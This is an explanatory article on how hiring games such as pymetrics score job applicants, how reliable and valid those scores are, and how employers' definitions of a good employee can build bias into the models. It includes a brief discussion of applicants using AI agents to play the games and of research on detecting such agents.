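# Cognitive-test games in hiring: how employers define a good employee, and what follows for fairness

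## What hiring games are and how employers use them

Hiring games are short computer tasks that employers ask job applicants to complete before deciding whom to interview. Psychologists built the original versions of many of these games to study things like attention, memory, risk-taking and trust. Applicants play in a web browser or phone app, and software turns their clicks, timings and choices into a score.

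*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) traces the testing of applicants from Chinese civil service examinations to the US government's tests of soldiers in the two world wars, which private employers then adopted. Some vendors now use a newer scoring method. They ask an employer to pick out current employees it considers good, have those employees play the games, and use machine learning (software that finds patterns in past examples) to find applicants who play as they do. The best-documented vendor of this kind is pymetrics, a New York company that the hiring-software firm Harver bought in 2022.

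### One application, start to finish

Suppose a woman applies online for a sales job at a large insurer that uses pymetrics. After she fills in the application form, the insurer sends her to the games platform, where she plays 12 or 16 games. These take about 25 minutes on average, according to Harver's *pymetrics for Game-Based Assessments*. In one of them, red and green dots flash up and she must click only when she sees red. Afterwards she can choose to state her sex and her race or ethnicity. A model specific to this job converts her play into a score, which puts her in one of three tiers: "Not Recommended", "Recommended" or "Highly Recommended". If she is in one of the upper two tiers, someone may read her CV and interview her. If she is in the lowest, she will most likely be rejected, quite possibly without anyone having opened her application.

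Employers most likely rejected the candidates pymetrics did not recommend, but this is an inference. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained pymetrics' own records but could not see what employers did with the recommendations. They treat "not recommended" as equivalent to rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for people to read. Rieke and Bogen (2018), in *Help Wanted*, a report for the civil-rights technology group Upturn, also wrote that pymetrics' clients set a threshold and that candidates below it were automatically rejected, though the company might point them to other jobs that seemed to suit them better.

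The same records give the only solid count of how widely employers used the system. Bommasani and colleagues counted 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Most of these employers had annual revenues of at least $5 billion. The jobs were mainly white-collar, but about one in eight applications was for manual work moving goods and materials.

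On average the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. At that rate a position with 2,404 applicants would have about 1,400 left, so the employer would need other filters to decide whom to interview. A poor result can also affect an applicant's later applications, because the platform keeps her gameplay for 330 days and scores the same session again if she applies to another pymetrics client in that time.

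Hiring specialists usually divide the process into four stages: *sourcing* (advertising and attracting candidates), *screening* (narrowing the pool), *interviewing*, and *selection* (making the final choice and the offer). Employers use the games for screening. Rieke and Bogen observed that predictive tools rarely determine who gets a job but often determine who is rejected, and that most of these rejections happen early in the process.

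### Three ways of scoring a game

Two vendors can offer games that look much alike and mean quite different things by a high score.

In the simplest design, the game measures a fixed ability, and more of it is better. Someone who can repeat a longer sequence of symbols scores higher on memory, whichever employer uses the game. HireVue, a large vendor of video interviews and tests, markets games of this kind. *7 Things You Need to Know About Game-Based Cognitive Assessments* (Parker, 2025), an article on the company's site, matches memory games to remote data entry, number games to bookkeeping, and attention games to software testing and content moderation. These games are aptitude tests in a new format. Someone still has to judge that memory matters for data entry, but the scoring uses no data about the employer's own staff.

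A second design compares the applicant with a profile that experts have written. An analyst studies the job and decides which traits it requires and how much of each, and the software reports how closely the applicant matches. A sample report from Arctic Shores (2017), another games vendor, gave a candidate's match with a target profile relative to a comparison group. The company or a partner had analysed the job and set the profile from traits in groups such as "cognition" and "drive". More of a trait need not be better under this design, because a profile for an auditor could well favour caution in the same game where a profile for a trader favours risk.

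In the third design, a model builds the profile instead of a person. The employer names incumbents (people already employed in the job) whom it considers good. They play the games, and the model learns what distinguishes their play from that of a comparison group drawn from the vendor's database. The applicant's fit score measures how closely her play matches the incumbents' play, not how well she performs. If the insurer's best sales agents happen to be slow and deliberate in the dot game, quick reactions could count against her.

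This third design is the main subject here because the employer's idea of a good employee shapes the score almost directly. An expert who writes a profile has to name the traits and can be asked to defend them, but an employer who supplies a list of good employees doesn't have to do either. Bommasani and colleagues describe the choice of those employees as the employer's main influence on a pymetrics model.

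In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues started with 322 recruiting companies and narrowed them to 18 that sold algorithmic assessments for screening. They relied only on what the companies published on their websites. Eight of the 18 built custom assessments from data on a client's past and current employees, and six used games. HireVue, pymetrics and the smaller firm Scoutible did both. Other vendors sold pre-built assessments, which were the same for every client, or what the survey called semi-custom assessments, which the vendor tailored to the job without employee data. A vendor could sell more than one type, as HireVue did with custom and pre-built assessments.

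### pymetrics, Harver and what is on sale now

The neuroscientist Frida Polli co-founded pymetrics. According to *Pymetrics*, a case note on Harvard's D3 site, the company was founded in 2011 and raised about $57 million. On 11 August 2022, Harver announced that it had completed its purchase of pymetrics. Harver (2022) presented pymetrics' "behavioral-based AI methodology" as an addition to its existing tests, which were of a different kind. The 2019 survey lists Harver as a semi-custom vendor of games and questions. In November 2022, Harver added a feature that let clients describe pymetrics results in terms of their own values and capabilities (Harver, 2022).

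Employers still use the games. The bank Standard Chartered has posted Harver's *Understanding Your Assessment*, which summarizes a July 2025 audit covering 119,242 women and 164,014 men who completed the games during 2024. Candidates still fall into tiers, which depend on their percentile rank "against a validated model".

It is harder to tell whether Harver still trains such models on a client's own staff. Its current pymetrics page says that the games, the validation methodology and candidates' results "carried over intact", and advertises more than 900 pre-built job profiles, but does not mention models trained on a client's employees. Harver's *Predictive Assessments Backed by Science* invites clients to request a bespoke profile, and its *Standard Job Profiles with Expanded Matching* recommends custom profiles for high-volume or critical jobs. The second, however, concerns a separate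 product that combines a personality questionnaire with tests of reasoning and job knowledge, so a custom profile there need not involve gameplay. On this evidence, the third design is well documented up to the end of 2022, but its use after that is uncertain, with some signs of a shift towards ready-made profiles.

HireVue's 2025 article describes only games that measure general abilities. Arctic Shores now calls its product a Task-Based Assessment, and its *A Guide to Your Assessment* (2026) explains to candidates how scoring and comparison groups work.

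### The pymetrics process and its vocabulary

The fullest description of how pymetrics built a model comes from an audit published in 2021. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, had access to the company's source code. pymetrics paid for the study and four of its eight authors worked there, although the outside auditors state that the company did not alter their methods or results. They set out six steps:

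1. An employer hires pymetrics to build a model for screening applicants to a particular job.
2. A pymetrics job analyst asks the employer what the job involves and how it measures performance.
3. Incumbents play the games, and the employer hands over data on how well they do their work. Those it rates as high performers, typically 50 to 100 people, become the in group.
4. A data scientist trains a model to tell the in group from an out group of past players, then checks it on a bias group, whose members have stated their sex and race, against the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for spotting unequal pass rates.
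5. pymetrics deploys the best-performing model that passes the check. Applicants play, and the employer receives the names of those who score well.
6. pymetrics goes on monitoring the model, repeating the fairness check on real applicants and looking at how the people hired turn out.

The insurer wants "good sales agents", which it must define in terms a computer can use. Suppose it settles on "sold more than the team's median last year". That is the *target variable*, the outcome the model has to predict. A *label* is the value of that variable for one person, so an agent who beat the median gets the label "good employee". A *feature* is a number that the software computes from gameplay and feeds to the model, such as an average reaction time of 410 milliseconds in the dot game.

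The *criterion* is the measure of job performance used later to judge the test. If the insurer checks after a year whether high scorers sold more policies than low scorers, the criterion is first-year sales. The target variable and the criterion can be the same measure or different ones. For example, an employer might choose its in group based on managers' opinions and later judge the model by sales. The model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

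The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants who pass a step. If 200 women apply to the insurer and 108 pass the games, the rate for women is 54%. Harver reports actual 2024 rates of 54.0% for women and 54.5% for men, with the pass mark at the 50th percentile. More than half of each group passed, so the percentile must refer to some comparison population and not to the applicants.

### Why vendors called this fairer than reading CVs

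Vendors begin their case for hiring games by pointing to discrimination in conventional hiring. Raghavan and colleagues cite decades of studies in which employers tended to discriminate against women and ethnic minorities, and a review which suggests that little had improved in 25 years. A CV contains plenty of information that a biased reader can use to discriminate. Even when the reader is not prejudiced, CVs favour privileged applicants, who are more likely to have the elite university degrees that many employers prize, as Rieke and Bogen note.

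Hiring games score applicants without using their names, schools or past employers. Harver sums up the pitch as "potential, not pedigree" and recommends the games especially for graduates and interns, who have little work history. It adds that the tasks are non-verbal, which should reduce the effect of language and culture. Another attraction of games is that they record what applicants do, whereas personality questionnaires record what applicants are willing to report about themselves.

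Trindel, Polli and Glazebrook, the first two from pymetrics, grant that technology is no "silver bullet" but object to judging it against an ideal when the practice it would replace is already failing women and minority applicants. In a white paper on bias, pymetrics (2023) went further and argued that software learns its bias from people, so anyone who dislikes the software's decisions should dislike human decisions even more.

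It is fair to ask that hiring games be compared with human hiring, and critics have mostly accepted this. Rieke and Bogen write that the claim to reduce interpersonal bias "should not be ignored". Some of the marketing was much less careful. On an older page for employers, pymetrics described its gameplay data as "free of bias, unlike resume data". Even if that were true, the model also learns from the employer's list of good employees, which is based on appraisals, sales figures or managers' opinions from the same workplace whose hiring the games are supposed to correct. The white paper's argument therefore also counts against its own product, since a model trained on people's judgments of their staff has learned from the people whose judgment it is supposed to improve on.

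Raghavan and colleagues raise another problem, which better appraisals would not fix. An employer has performance data only on the people it hired, so a model trained on that data favours applicants who resemble them, and nobody can find out how the rejected applicants would have performed. They do not think this settles the matter against the vendors, because no objective measure of a good employee exists and recruiters who read CVs also rely on subjective evaluations and a skewed hiring history.

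pymetrics seems to have understood the weakness. Rieke and Bogen had the impression in 2018 that the company knew employers' views of their top performers were very likely to carry racial and gender bias. Its remedy was to test each model for group differences and adjust the model. The employer's choice of good employees came up for review only if no model could pass; then, according to Wilson and colleagues, the job analyst might go back to the client and work out new criteria for picking them.

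## What the games record and how reliably

The software that Wilson and colleagues audited in 2020 turned pymetrics' twelve core games into 64 features, which were a model's only inputs. If a feature changes a lot from day to day, or reflects something other than the trait it is meant to measure, choosing more carefully which employees count as good won't fix it.

The company's patent, *Systems and Methods for Data-Driven Identification of Talent*, which dates to filings in 2014 and 2015, describes 17 tasks. Three of them, for risk-taking, restraint and planning, show how the games turn players' actions into data.

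### Three games, move by move

In the balloon task, the player clicks on a pump to inflate a cartoon balloon. Each click adds a small sum to a temporary account. She can collect the money whenever she likes, but if the balloon bursts first, she loses the money from that balloon. The patent's version lasted for about 80 balloons. The main feature is the number of clicks, and psychologists interpret more clicks as a greater willingness to take risks. Researchers often count clicks only for balloons that did not burst, because a burst cuts the count short. The patent also proposes measuring how people learn from errors and rewards. In this game, that could mean comparing a player's clicks just after a burst with her clicks just after she collects.

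In the go/no-go game, the player sees red and green dots and must press a key only for red. In the usual laboratory version, most signals require a press, so pressing becomes a habit the player has to resist. The standard measures are reaction time, how many red dots the player misses and how many green dots the player presses for by mistake. Psychologists treat misses as lapses of attention and mistaken presses as failures of restraint. According to the patent, employers may see impulsiveness as a fault, because it leads to rash decisions, or as an asset in a job that rewards risk-taking and quick action.

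Tower of London shows two sets of three pegs. In the target set, five coloured discs sit on one peg, and in the player's set the discs are scattered across all three. The player must rearrange their discs to match the target within a time limit, using as few moves as possible. The software can record the number of moves, the time per correct move and the pause before the first move. People who pause longer at the start tend to need fewer moves, so psychologists interpret the pause as planning, although an interruption can also cause it.

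### Would the same person get the same score again?

*Test–retest reliability* measures how well scores hold up over time. Researchers have the same people play twice and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means that the scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that the first score says nothing about the second. *Split-half reliability* is the correlation between two halves of a single session. The patent reports both for the three games:

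| Game | Two sessions, two weeks apart | Two halves of one session |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon task | 0.65 to 0.88 (40 students) | 0.88 to 0.96 (24 people) |
| Go/no-go | 0.82 (33 or 38 students; the patent gives both numbers) | 0.56 (23 people) |
| Tower of London, time | 0.69 (39 students) | 0.77 (24 people) |

Samples this small give imprecise estimates. With 39 students, a measured correlation of 0.69 is compatible with a true value from about 0.48 to 0.83. The go/no-go figures also look odd, since they suggest that scores are more consistent across two weeks than within one sitting. This could be due to chance or to a difference in the features used to calculate each figure.

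Even with a reliability of 0.69, many individual scores can change between sessions. If scores follow a bell curve, about one in four people who score in the top half the first time would score in the bottom half the second time. A score that combines many features will usually be more stable than any one of them, because some of the errors cancel out. But pymetrics reuses old sessions, so an applicant who plays on a bad day may have that result used by later employers too.

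Behavioural measures of risk-taking seem less stable than questionnaires. Bagaini and colleagues (2025) combined data from 579,114 respondents on 358 measures of risk preference, and found that people's reports of their own attitudes and habits were more stable over time than their behaviour in tasks. This weakens the case of vendors who present games as an improvement on questionnaires.

### Do the games measure what their names suggest?

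A test can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing, so psychologists also look for *convergent validity*, meaning that the test's scores agree with those from other accepted measures of the same trait.

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence* pooled 237 studies of the balloon task, with 51,932 participants. Test–retest reliability was satisfactory, but scores agreed little or not at all with other measures of risk-taking or with outcomes outside the laboratory. Results also depended on how each study set up and scored the task. The patent gives a more favorable account, citing correlations with questionnaires on impulsivity and sensation-seeking, but the pooled evidence is far larger and deserves more weight. Bagaini and colleagues also found low agreement across risk measures, which makes it doubtful that a single "risk-taking" trait exists for a game to measure.

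Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* that most risk tasks tend to misclassify random choices as risk-seeking. An applicant who makes mistakes because they are tired or confused could therefore be scored as risk-seeking.

Vendors can reasonably reply that the questionnaires may be at fault. *Assessing Problem-Solving in HR Contexts* (2026) compared scores from a five-minute problem-solving game with 78 people's questionnaire ratings of their own problem-solving. It found no significant agreement between the two and concluded that they provide complementary information. That may be so, but a game that measured nothing useful would have given the same result. Data on how people later perform at work would be needed to tell whether the game adds useful information or measures nothing useful.

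Games that test mental ability have a better record. *Game based assessments of cognitive ability in recruitment* (Leutner, Codreanu and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study from a vendor. Three of its four authors worked for HireVue. The study used 11,574 completed assessments, but each main result is based on a much smaller group.

To build the scoring model, the team had 565 paid volunteers play two short games, Numerosity and Shapedance, and take a conventional 20-question ability test. The team fitted a regression to predict the test score from simple features of play, such as the highest level reached and the share of levels won. The total number of Shapedance levels played was one of the two most influential features, and a higher number lowered the predicted score. Perhaps people who rushed through more levels also got more of them wrong.

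The predicted scores correlated with the real ones at 0.5, so the games accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the test. This is a fair result for two short games, but the team had trained the model to predict that same test, so some agreement was likely. The retest correlation was 0.68 among 102 people who played again within four months.

Leutner and colleagues also trained the model to narrow the gaps between groups, adding a penalty that made it give up some accuracy whenever its scores differed too much by age, sex or ethnicity. They then checked it on 3,107 job applicants whose data were not used in training. With the bottom third failing, the selection rates satisfied the four-fifths rule for every group. One stricter statistical test found a difference for women, which the researchers attributed to the large sample. These applicants came from the same pool as those used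 in training, with the same region and kinds of job, so the check does not show that the model would be as fair elsewhere. The pass mark was also lenient, and the same gap in scores would produce a lower impact ratio at a stricter one.

*The Relationship Between Game-Related Assessment and Traditional Measures of Cognitive Ability* (2024), a meta-analysis, cites a 2021 study with a much higher correlation. Landers and colleagues designed a set of small games around an established theory of intelligence, and the games correlated at 0.97 with general mental ability. That correlation is between two *latent* variables, which are statistical estimates of what several games, or several tests, have in common once measurement error has been removed. It is strong evidence that well-designed games can measure intelligence, but an employer sees an applicant's actual score, which still contains the error.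 Turning a test into a game does not reliably make it fairer. The games in the 2021 study produced about as much adverse impact as the conventional tests did. A thesis, *Game-Based Assessments of Cognitive Ability*, found smaller racial differences on games than on conventional tests, but its participants were applying for a job in a mock selection.

The meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.30 between game scores and conventional ability tests across 52 samples and more than 6,100 adults. Unreliable measures lower a correlation, and the usual correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With average reliabilities of 0.71 for games and 0.74 for tests, this correction would raise 0.30 to about 0.41. The study corrected each result separately and got 0.45. Individual correlations ranged from −0.35 to 0.75, and only three samples consisted of working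 people.

Surprisingly, the meta-analysis found that games designed to measure mental ability correlated with it no more strongly than other games did. One game it cites was built to measure conscientiousness but predicted mental ability better than conscientiousness. A vendor may therefore be testing intelligence while describing the game as a test of something else, and conventional intelligence tests are known to show large score differences between ethnic groups.

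Evidence that one game works is also weak evidence that others on the same platform do. Boutrouille, Fichet and Dinet (2026), in *A Serious Game for Soft Skills Assessment in Human Resources*, tested three parts of a hiring game called Yuzu on 39 adults. Two of the three authors work for the company that makes it. The listening module correlated at 0.89 with an established questionnaire, but it was itself a questionnaire placed inside a story. In the gambling module, average scores were equivalent to those on the original laboratory task. Two tests can have the same average and still rank people quite differently, so employers need more evidence than this. The teamwork module showed no meaningful correlation with its reference measure, probably because nearly everyone chose the cooperative replies. Boutrouille and colleagues conclude that vendors should have to validate each module separately.

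Wilson and colleagues did not examine whether pymetrics' own games measure human abilities, which they considered beyond their competence as computer scientists. The company showed them a confidential presentation of its validation studies, and they urged it to publish the results. A fit score can in principle work without convergent validity. If people who click more on the balloon sell more insurance, the clicks can help predict sales whether or not they measure risk-taking. What they measure matters more when someone has to explain the model. A job analyst who tells the insurer that its best agents are "risk-takers" is relying on a link between clicks and risk-taking that the research mostly fails to support.

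### Differences between groups

The pymetrics patent compares how different groups played, with roughly 290 to 350 people per task. It reports no significant difference by race on any task, although two tasks came close to the usual threshold. It found 17 differences by sex or age, nearly all small. Women took fewer risks on the balloon task and were slower at tapping a key, while men did slightly better on a memory task and on pattern recognition. Older players were better at reading emotions in faces. The largest difference was on Tower of London, where older players took longer per correct move. The correlation with age was 0.32, so age accounted for about 10% of the variation. Go/no-go showed no differences.

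In the 2020 audit, by contrast, Wilson and colleagues found significant differences between men's and women's scores on 19 of the 64 features by one statistical test and 30 by another. For race and ethnicity, they compared every pair of five groups on every feature and found differences in 17.5% or 33.4% of the 640 comparisons, depending on the test. These counts already allow for the number of comparisons. The two tests should nearly agree when there are only two groups, but here they don't, so the counts are best treated as rough.

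Sample size could account for much of the contrast. In a sample of 340, a correlation has to reach about 0.11 to be statistically significant, and 0.11 is the smallest significant difference in the patent. pymetrics' bias groups typically had more than 10,000 members. At that size, a correlation of 0.02 is significant, although the threshold is somewhat higher after correcting for many comparisons.

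The problem is worse for race, because the early database contained few Black or Hispanic players. Another sample in the patent, of 962 people, included 52 Black and 85 Hispanic players. If the task comparisons had the same mix, they would have included about 18 Black players, and a gap between Black and white players would have had to be about half a standard deviation to be detected. If an employer selected only on a feature with a gap that large and half the white applicants passed, only about 31% of the Black applicants would pass, far below what the four-fifths rule allows. The patent's finding of no difference by race is therefore weak evidence that none existed.

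The audit has the opposite problem. pymetrics's bias groups included about 2,000 people from each racial group, and in samples that large a gap of around a tenth of a standard deviation is significant. The audit counted the differences but didn't report their size, so many could be too small to affect who passes. The players and features had also changed since the patent, which may explain part of the contrast between the two results. The effect of these differences on selection rates depends on which features a model uses. pymetrics checked for this before deployment by sex and race, but not by age, which showed the largest difference in its patent.

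### Phones, practice and AI agents

An applicant's score also depends on the conditions in which she plays. The 2024 meta-analysis cites research in which scores on the same ability test differed between desktop computers and phones, and it predicts that screen size and connection speed will matter for games too. These conditions probably affect timed tasks most. When researchers compared paper and computer versions of ability tests, scores on the two versions correlated at 0.91 for untimed tests but only 0.72 for speed tests. pymetrics could rescale its data to correct for the average difference between web and phone play, but this would not help someone whose phone was unusually slow.

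Interruptions leave gaps in the data. By default, pymetrics left players out of its analyses if they had missed more than two of the twelve games, and filled smaller gaps with the feature's median value. Wilson and colleagues found that the amount of missing data differed between some racial groups, but that the method of filling the gaps made little difference to the fairness results.

The meta-analysis found that practice raises game scores, and people who play video games may have a head start. Vendors can reduce the advantage by letting everyone practise. Criteria, which sells a set of ability games called Cognify, lets applicants repeat each game's tutorial as often as they need before they start. In Leutner and colleagues' study, some of the 4,778 HireVue applicants who gave feedback asked for more practice time and better instructions.

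Coaching should help most with games in which a higher score is always better. Coaching for a fit score is harder because the applicant doesn't know how the employer's chosen staff played. A coach could teach an applicant to solve Tower of London in fewer moves without knowing whether this would bring her closer to the staff's profile.

Software can now play the games for applicants, who usually take them at home unsupervised. The 2020 auditors considered a related threat, that a client might fake its employees' gameplay, and thought this would be "very difficult", partly because someone would have to write software that plays like a human. General-purpose AI agents have since made this much easier, because they can view a web page and click on it without being programmed for the particular game.

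The best current evidence comes from psychology experiments. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four AI models take ten experiments through an ordinary web browser, ten times each. The experiments included tests of memory, perception and risky choice, with the same images and response buttons that human participants use. The models didn't finish many of the sessions. In those they finished, they reproduced some typical human patterns reliably and others not at all. Fernandez and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI agents signed up for online studies, passed the attention checks and gave answers that existing detection methods failed to catch.

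Detection may work better if vendors look at how someone plays as well as at the result. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) makes that case. The study gave 30 browser tasks, many of them classics of cognitive psychology, to 100 people and to agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hiring games already record timings and sequences of moves, so vendors have some of the data they would need. But the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to tell from people.

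Neither study used a commercial hiring game, so it is unknown how often applicants cheat this way or how often they succeed. Fast games such as go/no-go are probably harder for an agent that has to send a screenshot to a model and wait for a reply before each click. Tower of London gives it more time. An agent that plays better than the applicant will raise her score on an ability game, but flawless play could lower her fit score if the employer's good employees made ordinary human mistakes.

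## How the employer decides who is a good employee

Before pymetrics could train a model, the employer had to choose which current employees to train it on. Even if the games were perfectly reliable, the model could only learn how those particular employees play.

### From a job title to a list of names

The pymetrics job analyst surveyed the employer about the job and then, according to Wilson and colleagues, worked closely with it to decide who counted as a high performer. Vendors generally let the client choose the outcome. Raghavan and colleagues give performance reviews, sales numbers and length of stay as examples. An employer with no usable figures could ask managers to name their best people.

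| Decision | Who made it | What went on record |
|---|---|---|
| What the job involves | Employer, questioned by the analyst | Survey answers |
| Which measure shows good performance | Employer | The performance data it supplied |
| Who counts as a high performer | Employer, with the analyst | The list of people in the in group |
| How to build the model | A pymetrics data scientist | A checklist of over 100 questions |
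| Whether to release the model | A second data scientist | A review of the code and checklist |

The later decisions are much better documented than the earlier ones. The data scientist had to copy out figures such as accuracy and pass rates, and explain in writing any significant departure from the standard procedure. pymetrics could have automated much of this but kept it manual so that its staff would have to justify their work. Wilson and colleagues describe no similar written explanation from the employer of why it thought these employees were good.

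The training data also left out the incumbents' sex and race, which employers may be unwilling to share for reasons of privacy and consent. The data therefore showed how 75 people had played, but not whether all of them were men. The auditors considered the possibility that a client might supply a group of only one sex or race, and pymetrics relied on its test of the finished model to catch the effects.

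The size of the in group, typically 50 to 100 people, also affects what "good" means. An insurer with 1,000 sales agents can fill a group of 75 from its top 8%. With only 150 agents, it has to take the top half, so "good" means little more than "not below average".

Raghavan and colleagues point out that many companies keep poor records of performance. An employer may therefore use a measure simply because it is the one available. Some employees won't want to play the games or won't have time, and the busiest agents may well be among the best. The in group therefore consists of current employees who did well on the available measure and were willing and able to spend 25 minutes playing.

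### Two faults in a measure of performance

A performance measure can leave out part of the job, a problem psychologists call *criterion deficiency*. If a call centre rates workers by calls handled per hour, a worker who gets customers off the phone quickly can score better than a colleague who solves their problems so that they don't have to ring again. A model trained on this measure would give higher scores to applicants who play the games like the first worker.

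The fault is hard to avoid because performance has many parts, and each measure that researchers have used covers only some of them. *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance* (Viswesvaran and Ones, 2000) describes an attempt to identify these parts by borrowing the *lexical hypothesis* from personality research. According to this hypothesis, people coin words for the individual differences that matter in practice, so collecting all the words should give a complete list of traits. In the same way, collecting all the measures of performance should show what "performance" covers.

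A measure can also reflect things other than performance, which is called *criterion contamination*. Suppose a warehouse counts how many items each worker picks per hour. One worker has an aisle of small parts next to the packing station, and another has garden furniture at the far end of the building. The first will pick more items even if the second is quicker and more careful. If the shift manager gives the easy aisle to friends, a "good employee" label based on this count partly reflects who is friends with the manager.

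The bank could reduce the deficiency by also counting customers who ring back within a week. It would then have to decide how many repeat calls cancel out one extra call per hour. It can't work this out from its data, because the answer depends on how much it cares about speed compared with solving problems.

### How far supervisors agree

Supervisors can rate parts of a job that nobody keeps count of, such as whether colleagues rely on someone. But two supervisors may rate the same employee differently. Researchers measure *interrater reliability* by correlating two people's ratings of the same employees.

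Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, estimated the reliability between supervisors rating the same employee's overall performance at 0.52. Ratings by fellow employees seemed to agree even less. Each supervisor's own ratings were more consistent than ratings from different supervisors, so a supervisor can hold a steady opinion of an employee that other supervisors don't share.

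Psychologists have argued over this number for years, partly because it affects how good their tests look. When they correlate test scores with ratings, they often correct the result for the unreliability of the ratings, much as the meta-analysis of games corrected for unreliable games and tests. The correction is larger when supervisors agree less. A measured correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.31 if the reliability is 0.65, and 0.35 if it is 0.52.

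LeBreton and colleagues questioned both the 0.52 figure and its use in such corrections. A reply, *Corrections for criterion reliability in validity generalization*, combined three independent meta-analyses covering 66 samples and 18,582 people, and again found 0.52. It also defended supervisors' ratings as a useful and appropriate measure of performance. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) used 132 samples and a method that keeps very large studies from dominating the result, and found 0.65. Agreement between supervisors was lower for managers' jobs (0.57) than for others (0.68), and the study advises against using a single average for all jobs.

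The difference between a reliability of 0.52 and 0.65 matters little to an employer choosing an in group. Suppose the insurer has 150 agents and picks the 75 with the highest ratings. If a second supervisor rated the same agents, and ratings follow a bell curve, the two supervisors' top 75 would have about 51 names in common at a reliability of 0.52 and about 54 at 0.65. Two lists drawn at random would share 37 or 38. A stricter cut makes the lists less alike. If the insurer picked the top 75 of 300 agents, the lists would share about 37 names at 0.52 and 43 at 0.65. On either estimate, a large part of the in group is there because of which supervisor did the rating.

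The insurer could average the ratings of several supervisors. With a reliability of 0.52 for one supervisor, the standard formula gives 0.68 for the average of two and 0.81 for the average of four. Averaging reduces the effect of individual supervisors' quirks, but not of the views they share. If all four think that good agents are talkative, or that women lack drive, the average can be highly reliable and still reflect that belief. Disagreement also isn't always error, because one supervisor may have watched an agent with clients while another has only read her reports.

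### Race and sex differences in ratings

If supervisors' ratings are prejudiced, the gap between groups should be wider in ratings than in measures that depend less on opinion. US researchers have tested this for race. *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance* gathered 53 samples in which the same Black and white employees were measured both ways, and the average gap was about the same on each. With more data and narrower categories of performance, Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003), in *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance*, again found that the gaps in objective measures were very similar to those in ratings, if not larger.

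These results count against the view that bias enters mainly through supervisors' opinions. If supervisors routinely rated Black employees well below their measured output, the gap in ratings should have been clearly larger than the gap in output, and on average it wasn't.

But they don't show that the ratings were fair. The "objective" measures in the first meta-analysis included absences and cognitive test scores as well as output, and a test score is not job performance. Objective measures can also reflect how the employer treats people. If white agents get the better territories, those territories will raise both their sales and their ratings, so the two measures will agree.

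Equal ratings can hide bias too. An employer that sets a higher bar for Black applicants will tend to hire Black employees who are better than their white colleagues. If supervisors then give both groups the same average rating, they are underrating the Black employees. But a gap in ratings doesn't prove that supervisors are prejudiced, because unequal training or support could also produce it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how the employer hired people and assigned them work, not just their average ratings.

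Ratings may also mean different things for different groups. Kraiger and Ford (1990), in *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, combined 25 studies and found that ratings tracked measured work performance more closely for Black employees than for white ones. Perhaps supervisors watched Black employees' output more carefully, or gave more weight to other things, such as likeability, when rating white employees. In such a workplace, a white agent with ordinary sales is more likely than a Black agent with the same sales to reach the in group for reasons unrelated to sales, and a white agent with excellent sales is more likely to miss out.

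Machine-learning researchers sometimes treat the question as more settled than this evidence supports. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, write that performance reviews are often discriminatory, both because they are skewed against some groups and because they measure those groups' true quality less accurately. Kraiger and Ford's result suggests the opposite of the second claim, at least for Black employees and measured work performance. But all three of these meta-analyses of race are more than twenty years old, and supervisors may rate people differently now.

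They also cover only race. Gaps between men and women raise the same problem of interpretation, because a gap in ratings could come from prejudice, unequal assignments or both, and so could a matching gap in sales.

Even a modest gap in ratings changes who gets into the in group. If Black agents' ratings averaged 0.3 standard deviations below white agents', a cut-off that let in half of the white agents would let in about 38% of the Black agents. The model isn't given anyone's race, so the gap affects its scores only if the groups also play the games differently. The 2020 audit found many such differences but didn't report their size.

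Underrepresentation can do harm even when every rating is accurate. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), submitted to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, describes an employer with only a few older employees who excel and whose backgrounds differ from those of their younger colleagues. A model will learn mostly from the younger majority. With games, six of the insurer's 75 agents might be older people who sell well but play Tower of London slowly, and the 69 faster players would outweigh them.

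### Choices behind the numbers

An agent's sales total depends partly on which territory a manager assigned, although it looks safer than an opinion because anyone who adds it up will get the same number. An agent selling life insurance in a rich suburb will probably outsell an equally good one in a town where few people can afford it. An agent who took five months' parental leave will also have a low total for the year, and in most workplaces that agent is more likely to be a woman.

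The insurer can correct for this by counting sales per month worked, or by comparing each agent's sales with what is normal for the territory. Someone then has to decide which circumstances excuse a low total and which are the agent's responsibility. For example, a shortage of repeat customers could be bad luck or a sign that the agent neglected them.

Fawkes and colleagues call decisions like the assignment of territories *extra-classificatory policies*. These are things the organisation controls, outside the model, that change the outcomes the model learns from. Their example is a bank that uses one model to approve loans and another to set interest rates. A borrower charged a higher rate is more likely to default, and the bank's records then make people like her look like worse risks. In the same way, if the insurer starts new agents in poor districts and most of its Black agents are new,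 its records will make Black agents look like weak sellers.

Tenure, or how long people stay, appeals to employers because replacing staff is expensive. But tenure also depends on how the employer treats its employees. An employee who leaves after eight months because her manager bullied her gets the same label as one who left because she was bored, and someone who wanted to leave but had no other offer counts as a success.

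Barocas and Selbst describe a firm, Evolv, that built a tool to predict which employees would leave. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Because US neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance could also be closely linked to race, and Evolv dropped it from the model. Other companies kept using it. Dropping distance did not change the target variable. If people with long journeys leave sooner, fewer of them will be among the long-serving employees the model is trained on. Hiring games never collect addresses, so an employer that chose its in group by tenure could have the same problem, and the list of features would not reveal it.

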